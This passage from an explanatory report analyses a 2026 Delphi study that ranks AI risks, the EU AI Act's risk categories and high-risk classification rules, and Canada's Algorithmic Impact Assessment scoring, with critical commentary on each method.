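Alexander Saeri and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the first, ran a Delphi study to turn the list into a ranking and published it in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times without knowing who gave which answer. Between rounds they see the spread of answers and the reasons given, and they can change their own answers. The aim is to clear up misunderstandings and let experts learn from each other without deferring to the famous ones. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded this study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say it did not influence the data or the analysis.

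The researchers recruited through emails to a database of experts, nominations by those experts, a public form where people could nominate themselves, and professional networks. They tracked responses only for the emails and the experts' nominations, through which they invited 826 people, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. This implies that about 109 of the 272, or two in five, came through the form or the networks. To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI risk or governance.

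The experts came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. Men made up 68% of the panel. The largest group worked at universities, while nine experts worked at companies developing the most advanced AI and twelve worked in government.

The researchers acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. They also cite evidence that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They defend their choice of specialists by arguing that general forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart.

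Experts rated severity only for areas in which they claimed expertise, so 163 people rated lack of transparency and only 34 rated environmental harm. If every expert exaggerated equally, the order of the risks would stay the same. But if people who study competition between AI companies are more pessimistic than people who study toxic content, competition will rank higher even if the two risks are equally bad. The researchers suggest that experts may feel more concern about their own areas.

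The first round took place in September 2025 and the others in October and November. In the later rounds, experts saw histograms of the previous ratings, anonymous comments and a summary of those comments, which was AI-generated in one published example. Their own earlier answers were already filled in, which saved time but also made it easiest to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds.

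### The severity scale

For each risk, each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm to show how likely each level was in the next five years. Someone who gave 5 points to level 1, 15 to level 2, 35 to level 3, 30 to level 4 and 15 to level 5 would be giving catastrophe, the top level, a 15% chance. The mean severity of that answer is 3.35, and the study ranks risks by the average of these means across experts.

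Descriptions for ten areas of harm defined the levels: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. Three of them look like this in shortened form:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
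| 2 Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy or permanent authoritarian rule |

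"Catastrophic" here can mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion with no deaths. The entries in a row are supposed to be about equally bad, but they probably aren't. Level 4 starts at about 100 casualties or $100 million, which is $1 million per casualty. Level 5, the top level, starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. Relative to deaths, money therefore counts ten times as heavily at level 5 as at level 4. The researchers give an example that goes the other way, saying that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

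They reply that any single scale for 24 risks will be somewhat imprecise, and that fixing this would take a separate Delphi study to agree on the scale. They tested the draft survey on six experts, who thought aloud as they filled it in. The test led them to raise the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

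The change left a gap between levels 4 and 5. A loss of $50 billion fits neither, and one panellist asked which to choose. The researchers decided against adding a sixth level because it would make the survey harder to answer without making it much more precise. But the gap is awkwardly placed, because damage of a little over $10 billion a year adds up to more than $50 billion over the five years the survey covers.

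Some panellists added up losses over five years. In comments on cyberattacks, fraud and false information, they treated $20 billion a year as catastrophic because it totals $100 billion over that period. One wrote that financial scams using AI already meet that threshold. Another calculated that losses would reach level 5 if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, even if society as a whole were flourishing. Other experts presumably had a sudden disaster in mind. The average combines both interpretations, so a reader can't tell how much of a 15% chance of "catastrophe" comes from a pandemic and how much from ordinary fraud continuing for five years.

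A related problem is whether to count all the harm or only the harm that AI adds. During the study, one panellist asked whether ratings should compare the world with one without AI. Vasco Grilo made a similar point afterwards in a comment on *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), the Effective Altruism Forum post that announced the results. He wondered whether the probabilities would be much lower if they covered AI alone than if they covered every source of the same harm. If not, AI may just have become associated with risks that existed before it. The definitions limit each risk to harm involving AI but give no rule for counting a fraud that would have happened anyway with a human writing the emails, so Grilo's question can't be answered from the survey.

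The scale works worst for AI welfare. None of the ten areas covers harm to an AI system, so the researchers told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Several experts wrote that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question. The researchers left AI welfare out of the main figures, put the data in a supplement and warned readers not to take the low ratings as a judgment that the subject is unimportant. They still count it in their claim that all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, although only 23 of the risks have usable ratings.

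### The top five

These are the five risks with the highest mean severity if companies and governments carry on as they do now:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% confidence interval | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 84 |
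| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 71 |

The order within the table means very little. Three risks tie, and only 0.05 separates first place from fifth. False information would have tied for first if everyone who rated it had moved 5 of their 100 points up one level.

The chances of catastrophe differ more, but all five intervals overlap between 16.9% and 18.1%. Two risks can still differ when their intervals overlap. The gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is 8.7 points, with a standard error of about 3.4 points, judging from the interval widths and assuming the two groups of raters were independent. A gap 2.6 times its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance. The 4.9-point gap between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics is only 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be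 due to chance. These figures are rough because some experts rated both risks, but the data are public, so anyone could run a proper test. The intervals show only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, and don't account for the possibility that the experts are wrong as a group.

False information is in the top five by mean severity because experts thought it very likely to cause moderate or severe harm. Its average severity is 3.21 when the catastrophic level is left out, compared with 3.08 for dangerous capabilities. Misalignment misses the top five, although in the published figures its chance of catastrophe is about 17%, compared with 12.8% for false information.

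On the study's scale, level 5 can mean many times more deaths than level 4, so scoring it as 5 understates its severity. Scoring it as 10 gives a clearer order: dangerous capabilities 4.57, weapons and cyberattacks 4.54, power centralization 4.37, competitive dynamics 4.32 and false information 4.08. Competitive dynamics drops from a tie for first to fourth of the five. A government that mainly wants to prevent disasters should therefore use the column for catastrophic harm and treat false information as a different kind of problem.

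Two of the three top-ranked risks also overlap considerably. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI to attack others, while "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as weapons design or deception, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. The researchers acknowledge that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon fits both. They say in a supplement that the taxonomy's designers meant its categories not to overlap, but the repository paper says that its domains are not mutually exclusive. Both risks may rank high partly because experts rated the same fear twice.

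Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The researchers warn against combining these figures, because they never asked about the combined probability and the risks are probably correlated. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But they may not be independent, since a single AI-assisted cyberattack could count under several headings.

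### What experts worry about most

The study's second ranking avoids the problem of different raters because all the experts saw all 24 risks. Each picked up to three that concerned them most over the same five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and surveillance at scale (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each).

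Random picks would give each risk at most 12.5%, so the experts' choices show a real preference, but no risk came close to a majority. Three of the top five risks by severity are also in the top five by concern; the exceptions are competitive dynamics and false information. The taxonomy affects the ranking by concern too. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality are closely related, and if they were one category, between 22% and 44% of the experts would have picked it, depending on how many chose both, and it might well have ranked first.

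Overreliance on AI ranks eighth by concern and 20th by severity, the largest reported difference between the rankings. The researchers suggest that people may pick risks outside their field because those risks are prominent, or that they may care about something the severity scale doesn't measure.

The panellists' comments fit the second explanation fairly well. One panellist who chose overreliance described a slow loss of judgment that reinforces itself and is hard to reverse once institutions depend on AI. None of the ten areas of harm clearly covers lost skills or emotional dependence, and a five-year limit understates slow harms. The same expert deliberately passed over likely risks, such as data leaks, that society would probably fix soon. So "concern" seems to include how long a harm lasts and how well others are dealing with it. A school deciding how its pupils should use chatbots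 may learn more from the ranking by concern than from the ranking by severity.

### What mitigation changes

The experts also rated every risk in a second scenario, in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce AI risks. The researchers kept the description short because a detail such as a percentage of national income might have anchored the experts' answers. They acknowledge that the experts therefore imagined different policies.

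Mean severity fell for every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. Experts still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralization (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Their comments suggest why they expect these risks to persist. For instance, data centres will keep using energy, and the companies that build AI are best placed to profit from it. The estimate for environmental harm has the least support, with 34 raters, and one panellist who chose this risk as a top concern noted that the problem was already severe without AI.

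The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%. The researchers suggest three possible reasons for large drops: the risk may be easier to reduce, measures may already be under way, or a risk that starts high may have further to fall. The last reason doesn't explain this case, because the chances for dangerous capabilities, weapons and power centralization all started higher but fell by about two-fifths, while the chance for competitive dynamics fell by more than half.

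Some experts think the problem is tractable. One wrote that AI companies could form a shared insurance company and police each other through it, with small nudges from government, but was less sure about competition between countries. Part of the drop, though, may come from the scenario, which assumes that companies try to reduce risk. Competitive pressure is a main reason they might not, so an expert who accepts the assumption is already imagining a milder race.

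For the same reason, the difference between the scenarios is a poor guide to where money would do most good. The study didn't assess how easily or cheaply anyone could reduce each risk. A foundation with a million dollars can't tell from the ranking whether to spend it on a 12% risk that nobody knows how to reduce or a 7% risk with an obvious remedy. The researchers describe their priorities as based on perceived danger and propose a further Delphi study on which measures work.

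The researchers also argue that many frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is true, and even a 1% chance would be alarming. But they say elsewhere that the percentages, which nobody can check against events until 2030, summarise beliefs rather than measured frequencies, and that 10% is only a reference point for comparing risks. The five risks above the 10% line are all at 11% or 12%, and misalignment is just below it at 9%, so a slightly different wording of the severity levels could have changed which side some of them fell on.

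### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

Finally, the experts rated seven types of actor on two five-point scales, one for how vulnerable each is to a risk and one for how responsible each is for dealing with it. In the study, vulnerability includes exposure, and responsibility combines an actor's duty to act, its ability to act and its role in causing the harm.

| Actor | Typical median vulnerability | Typical median responsibility |
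|---|---|---|
| People affected by AI, such as job applicants | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| AI users | 4–5 | At most 3 |
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 3–4 | 4–5 |

Governments, regulators and standards bodies also typically scored 4 or 5 for responsibility. Companies that provide computing power and data scored only 2 for vulnerability on most risks. The experts separately rated 14 industries and judged information, finance and national security the most vulnerable.

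The researchers counted these ratings as reaching consensus if at least 90% of answers lay within one point of the median and a minimum share fell exactly on it. The main text gives that share as more than 60%, but a supplement gives it as more than 50%. When the median is at an end of the scale, such as 5, at least half the answers must equal it, so the 50% version is almost automatic. A median of 3 guarantees much less agreement. The 90% requirement, however, is stricter at a median of 5, where only 4 and 5 count as close, than at a median of 3, where 2, 3 and 4 all do. Consensus was far more common at the top of the scale, with 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings reaching it, compared with 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. The researchers set no consensus rule for severity because each answer was a spread of probabilities. The experts disagreed sharply about the chance of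 catastrophe, so the severity ranking averages widely differing answers.

The gap between the vulnerable and the responsible comes partly from how the terms are defined. An applicant who never sees the hiring software can't change it and didn't cause its errors, so she scores low on two of the three parts of responsibility, the third being duty. The researchers note that the same gap exists in aviation and medicine, where passengers and patients bear the harm and manufacturers and regulators have to prevent it. But they argue that those industries have binding standards and liability rules that make the responsible parties pay for failures, while AI mostly doesn't yet.

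Panellists disagreed about responsibility in ways that more data won't resolve. One rated regulators minimally responsible for fraud, comparing them to judges, who don't commit the crimes they rule on. Another thought chatbot makers were no more responsible for lost call-centre jobs than solar panel makers are for lost mining jobs. The study used a single score for responsibility, so an expert who thinks regulators have a strong duty but little technical ability could give the same rating as one who thinks the reverse.

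*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Repository's web page on the results, says that experts point to stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination. Some panellists did call for regulation, and the responsibility scores give some support to rules for developers. But the survey did not ask the panel to compare policies, so these recommendations are mostly the researchers' interpretation of the scores.

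## The risk categories of the EU AI Act

Unlike the experts' ranking of kinds of harm, the EU's AI Act has legal force. It sorts uses of AI into levels, and the level determines what a company must do before it sells or uses a system. The evidence for a system's level is mostly the company's own account of what the system is for.

### Four levels of duties

| Level | Examples | Duties | Highest fine |
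|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring; scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases | Stay off the market and out of use | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| High-risk systems | CV sorting; credit scoring; exam scoring | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and other requirements | €15 million or 3% |
| Systems with transparency duties | Chatbots; deepfake generators | Tell people that they are dealing with AI or looking at its output | €15 million or 3% |
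| Everything else | Spam filters | None specific to the level | None specific to the level |

The maximum fine is the larger of the two figures, or the smaller one for smaller companies. The two middle levels, high risk and transparency, have the same maximum, so they differ mainly in how much work they require. The duties for high-risk systems run from Article 8 to Article 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, while the transparency duties are in Article 50.

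The levels also overlap. The Act prohibits employers from using AI to read their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Outside workplaces and schools, emotion recognition is normally high-risk, and whoever uses it must also tell the people affected. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* gives the example of a customer service line that analyses callers' moods to route their calls. Duties from both the second and third levels would apply to that line.

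The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices. Eight of the prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The ninth covers AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, and applies from 2 December 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a provider can break this prohibition with a tool designed for something else if such images are a foreseeable result, users can reproduce them without much technical work, and the tool lacks adequate safeguards. Safeguards therefore affect whether the ninth prohibition applies, but they have almost no effect on whether a system is classed as high-risk.

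### Where the levels came from

The idea of matching rules to levels of risk came partly from Germany. In October 2019 the Data Ethics Commission, an expert body appointed by the federal government, proposed a pyramid with five levels. A system's level would depend on how likely it was to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. Systems at the base would need no special rules. Higher levels would bring transparency duties, then approval before use, then continuous supervision, and the top level would bring a full or partial ban.

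The European Commission mentioned the German proposal in its White Paper on AI in February 2020 but suggested a simpler test. An application would be high-risk if significant risks were likely both in its sector, such as healthcare or transport, and from its particular use. A hospital's appointment system would meet the first condition but not the second. A few uses, including recruitment, would count as high-risk in any sector.

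The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act returned to several risk levels. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, lists them as unacceptable, high and limited risk. The Council and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, with a separate tier for models with systemic risk. The final law looks like the German pyramid, but it uses a list to assign systems to levels, which is closer to the White Paper's approach.

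### Two routes to the high-risk level

Article 6(1) covers products regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and if the product also needs a check by an outside body before sale. AI that controls a lift's emergency brake would qualify if the lift needs such a check, but AI that chooses the lift's music would not. This route relies on older laws to determine which products are dangerous enough to need an independent inspection. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the Commission reads the inspection condition broadly, so the rule may capture more products than businesses had assumed.

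Article 6(2) covers stand-alone uses. Annex III names eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Annex III covers only the specific uses it lists within each of these areas. For example, it includes systems that price life or health insurance for individuals, but not systems that price car insurance.

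The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads both routes. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026. The original deadline was 2 February, according to Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems*. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them, so a company that departs from them takes a risk.

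### The exemption and its exception

Article 6(3) lets some Annex III systems out of the high-risk level. A system qualifies if the provider (the company that develops it or markets it under its own name) intends it to do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a text
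- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing files

The conditions share the idea that such a system doesn't materially influence the decision. A system needs to meet only one of them, and the European Commission writes that providers don't have to assess separately whether it poses a significant risk. The Commission accepts that some risk may remain. But it wants providers to read each condition narrowly and in light of the rule about material influence, so matching a product to a phrase in the list isn't enough.

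The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Using people's age or height to predict how well they will do a job is profiling, but only sorting them by age or height may not be.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must write down their reasons and register the system in an EU database before it goes on the market. An authority can later disagree and demand corrections, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

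### Classifying the hiring system

The hiring company from the first section would classify its system in these steps:

1. The system learned from past recruiters' decisions and infers a score from each application, so it is an AI system under the Act.
2. It doesn't carry out a prohibited practice. If the company added a feature that inferred its recruiters' moods from their webcams, the prohibition would normally apply to that feature, and no safeguard would make it lawful.
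3. It isn't a product, or part of a product, under the Annex I laws, so Article 6(1) doesn't apply.
4. Annex III includes systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The system does both, so it is high-risk unless the exemption applies.
5. It doesn't perform a narrow procedural task, because it scores people. Nor does it only prepare for an assessment, since its score is an assessment. It also profiles applicants, which rules out the exemption by itself.

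The system is therefore high-risk. Having recruiters read the borderline rejections removed 70% of the company's wrong rejections, but it doesn't change the category. The European Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so adding it can't move the system to a lower category.

Small changes in what a tool does can matter more than large changes in how well it works. These are some of the Commission's own examples from recruitment:

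| Tool | Classification in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for recruiters | High-risk | It evaluates candidates |
| Writes job descriptions from skills that a recruiter has chosen | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Chooses the required skills, then recommends candidates whose CVs match them | High-risk | It shapes who can succeed |
| Checks past hiring decisions for bias, using anonymised data | Exempt | It looks for patterns in finished decisions |
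| Looks for unusual decisions by evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics | High-risk | It profiles the recruiters |
| Organises CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt | Limited function with no material effect on selection |
| Ranks vacancies for a jobseeker who uses the tool privately | Outside Annex III | The jobseeker controls it |

Most of these distinctions make sense. A recruiter who gets a ranked list may never look at the bottom of it, while a jobseeker who gets a poor list of vacancies can search elsewhere. The treatment of the CV database is more doubtful. If the database fails to recognise an applicant's foreign nursing qualification, she won't appear when recruiters search for "registered nurse", although nobody scored or rejected her. This affects her chances as much as a low score would, and the error is harder to notice. An authority could argue that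 the database materially influences selection, but the provider can point to an example that appears to exempt it.

### Systems with no single purpose

The test is harder to apply to a general chatbot, which can rank CVs, write poems and explain tax forms. Under the Act, the test depends on the provider's intended purpose, as set out in instructions, advertising and technical documents. In the draft, the European Commission proposes that a system's purpose includes high-risk uses if these materials present it as broadly useful and don't consistently limit it or exclude those uses. This applies especially when such uses are feasible and easy to foresee.

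Prohibiting a high-risk use in the terms of service won't keep a system out of the high-risk category if the provider's other material promotes that use. Suppose a company prohibits recruitment in its terms, but its website shows a manager asking the chatbot to pick the five best applicants. The chatbot would be high-risk unless the company removed the advertisement and described the limit clearly in all its materials. DLA Piper (2026) calls the rule in effect a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and notes that many providers do advertise such systems for recruitment or legal research.

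The rule keeps providers from earning money from high-risk uses while disclaiming them in small print. But two companies could sell the same model and end up at different risk levels because one wrote stricter documentation, which reduces risk only if customers follow it.

If a customer ignores the limit, the provider's duties can pass to the customer. Under Article 25, a company that changes the intended purpose of a chatbot that is not high-risk to ranking job applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system. This makes someone legally responsible, but a small employer that pastes twenty CVs into a chatbot may not realize that it has taken on a software maker's obligations.

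### Draft guidelines and later deadlines

The consultation on the draft guidelines was due to close on 23 June 2026 (William Fry, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*), but the Commission later accepted comments until 23 July. It had not adopted a final version by 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500. The guidelines published in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November cover only the transparency duties (Jones Walker, *Label Me This*, 2026). The rule on general-purpose systems could therefore still change.

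Companies have more time than they expected. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties:

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The reasons were practical and did not include a finding that hiring software or medical AI had become safer. National authorities weren't ready, and neither were the technical standards that tell companies how to meet the requirements. The European Parliament notes that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

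The new dates also mean that systems in the same risk category can face different duties. A high-risk system that reaches the market before its date is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly afterward. A hiring tool launched on 1 December 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, while an identical tool launched two days later would have to comply, even though both pose the same risk to applicants. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

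### Changing the list

A fixed list can fall behind the technology, so the Commission must review Annex III every year and can amend it without a new law. Under Article 7, it can add a use only if the use belongs to one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk at least as great as that of uses already listed. Adding a dangerous use outside those areas would require new legislation. The Commission can remove a use only if it finds that the use no longer poses significant risks and that removing it wouldn't lower the overall level of protection.

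Article 7 gives eleven criteria for judging the risk. Most of them fit the split into hazard, exposure and vulnerability from the first section:

| What the criterion concerns | Criteria in Article 7 |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The system's purpose; the data it uses; its autonomy and whether people can override it |
| Exposure | How widely people use it; how severe the harm could be and how many people it could reach |
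| Vulnerability | Whether people can opt out; imbalances of power; whether they can reverse the result |
| Past harm | Reported harm or serious concerns |
| Reasons to leave a use off | Its benefits; protection that other laws already give |

Article 7 lists reasonable criteria but gives them no weights and no scale. It doesn't show whether mild, reversible harm to millions of people outweighs the ruin of a few hundred lives. Comparing a new use with existing entries doesn't settle the question, because the Act gives no measured risk for any of them. The Act also doesn't specify whether a new use must match the average entry or only the mildest one.

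### The objection that the Act doesn't measure risk

The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, but a system can be classified under Annex III without estimating either. *AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) objects that the Act sorts systems by broad areas of application and lacks a clear method for assessing risk in concrete situations. It proposes building scenarios for each case, using a framework from climate research that covers hazard, exposure, vulnerability and available responses. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) similarly argues that the categories rest on little empirical evidence, leave no room for real case-by-case classification and don't properly weigh risks against benefits.

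Annex III treats hiring systems as high-risk regardless of how many people they affect, although the same error rate wrongly rejects far more people on a large job platform than at a small firm. Meanwhile, a companion chatbot with millions of lonely users may only have to disclose that it is an AI, provided that it doesn't manipulate them in a prohibited way and its provider hasn't marketed it for a listed use.

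The best defence of a list is that it is easy to apply and predictable. A company must classify its system before the system goes on the market, when there may be no record of harm from which to estimate a probability. It can read Annex III while designing the product and budget for the duties. An authority can check the classification against the product's documents without repeating a statistical study, and the same use gets the same category in every member state. If the categories depended on measured risk, companies would also have more room to choose favourable assumptions, such as a baseline that makes their system look safer.

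The Act also requires providers to assess and reduce a system's risks once it is classed as high-risk, so the list serves to decide who must do a proper risk assessment. Including a mild use is a tolerable mistake, because its provider pays for an assessment that finds little wrong. Leaving out a dangerous use is much worse, because the Act then requires no such assessment and the evidence for adding it may never appear. The objection is therefore strongest against the gaps in Annex III, and much weaker against its treating large and small employers alike.

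### How often the category is clear

The argument from predictability fails if companies can't tell which category their systems are in. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, tested the draft law on 106 systems used in business and published the results as *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk. The other 40% were unclear, so the share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The Commission had expected 5% to 15%. The unclear cases mostly involved critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

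Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, had experts in law and computer science classify AI products and projects from a German database. They estimated that the Act would regulate about 30% of them, and they too found that it was often unclear how some provisions applied. They warned that the database wasn't representative. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the samples differ and the 30% includes more than high-risk systems.

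Both studies used drafts of the law that predate the final exemption in Article 6(3) and the guidelines. The exemption should move some systems out of the high-risk level, but companies can misjudge whether it applies. The guidelines give examples, which help at least with similar products. Even the Commission mixes up two of the exemption's conditions in its draft guidelines, where it exempts the CV database as a narrow procedural task but cites the provision for preparatory tasks. The error doesn't change the result, since meeting one condition is enough. In November 2026, Legal 500 still described classification as the central issue for most businesses, but its guide is written for companies that need legal advice, so it is weak evidence of how many struggle with classification.

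The draft makes a better study possible because it contains twenty worked examples for recruitment alone, nine of them high-risk, six outside Annex III and five exempt. Researchers could give companies the descriptions without the classifications and see how often the companies agree with the Commission and with each other.

The EU database will be incomplete once the duties apply. Companies that use the exemption have to register, so the public will be able to see how many do. A company that decides its tool is outside Annex III altogether doesn't have to register it or document its reasons under Article 6. The database will therefore omit dangerous systems whose makers wrongly believe the list doesn't cover them, and these are the mistakes that matter most.

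## Grading a single system in Canada and China

Under the EU's list, a hiring tool that makes many mistakes falls into the same category as one that makes few. Canada and China have schemes for assessing individual systems more closely. A Canadian federal department answers a questionnaire about its system, adds up the points and converts the total into one of four levels. China's cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, has proposed five levels, described in words, for companies' products as well as government systems.

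### How the Canadian score works

Federal departments have had to complete the questionnaire, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, since the Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019. It covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, such as a system that recommends who should receive a benefit. The current edition, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation:

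| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, the people served, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | What it can do, who built it, who answers for it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs or changes with use | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment; whether they can be reversed | 20 | 52 |
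| Data | Personal information, security classification, accuracy and bias | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk areas** | | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | Whom the department consulted, and when | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking measures | Data quality, fair procedure, privacy | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation areas** | | **41** | **77** |

The points from the six risk areas make up the raw impact score. Mitigation points count only if they reach 80% of the maximum, which takes 62 points out of 77. The department then deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level:

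| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

A Level I system may make decisions without direct human involvement. The department needs no peer review, staff training or special approval, and it doesn't have to notify the people affected, but it must publish a general explanation of how the system reaches common decisions. The requirements for peer review and human involvement become stricter at higher levels. Some duties apply at every level, including consulting lawyers before development starts, monitoring the results and giving people a way to challenge a decision.

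Suppose a department builds a system that recommends whether to approve disability benefits. It scores 12 points for the project, 9 for the system, 8 for the algorithm, 5 for the decision, 27 for impact and 27 for data. The total is 88 points, or 52%, which is Level III. With 61 mitigation points, the system stays at Level III, but with 62 its score falls to 88 × 0.85 = 74.8, or 44%, which is Level II.

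The 62nd mitigation point therefore lowers the risk score by 13.2 points, while the 61 before it and the 15 after it don't change it. De-risking measures alone can earn 67 points, so a department could get the deduction without earning any points for consulting anyone.

The deduction changes a system's level only if its raw score is in the lower part of its band. Systems move from Level II to Level I if they score up to about 30%, from III to II up to about 59%, and from IV to III up to about 88%. This covers roughly half of the Level IV band but only a fifth of the Level II band, because 15% of a high score is more points than 15% of a low one. The riskiest systems therefore gain the most from the deduction, which makes sense only if their safeguards work.

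A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch. A system could start at Level III and launch at Level II, with lighter duties, if the department put enough measures in place to earn 62 points. That is a reasonable reward for making a system safer, but the questions are mostly about whether a measure exists. Two departments with the same recourse process on paper would get the same points even if one answers appeals in a week and the other takes a year.

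### A published assessment

Departments must publish their final results, so outsiders can check the arithmetic. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* cover a model that sorts old employment insurance claims. Officials face about 300,000 recalculations a year because new information about a claimant's earnings can change the benefit. The model predicts whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so the department can close the "no change" files and have its officers work on the rest.

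The system got 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points, which made it Level I. The department probably used an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, since the number of questions matches in nearly every area. That edition had maximums of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points, and the deduction required 37 mitigation points. If so, the system had too few points for the deduction and its final score should equal its raw score, which it does. This is consistent with the rule but doesn't show the deduction being applied.

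On that scale, 30 points is 24%, and three more would have put the system in Level II. Several debatable answers could have made that difference. The department answered that its clients are not particularly vulnerable, although many people claim employment insurance because they have just lost a job. It also expected "little to no impact" on their economic interests, while describing a worst case in which someone owed a higher benefit is classified as "no change".

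That answer is easier to defend because the question is about what the impact "will likely be", and most claimants would lose nothing. But a questionnaire about likely impacts gives little weight to unlikely ones, however bad they are for the person affected.

The department also reports that the model identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%. This could mean that it recognises nine in ten of the unchanged claims, in which case the figure doesn't measure how often it closes a file wrongly. It could also mean that nine in ten of the claims it labels "no change" are unchanged, so one in ten of the closed files would have led to a different benefit. Officers make random checks and recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it, but claimants who don't know they are owed money have little reason to ask.

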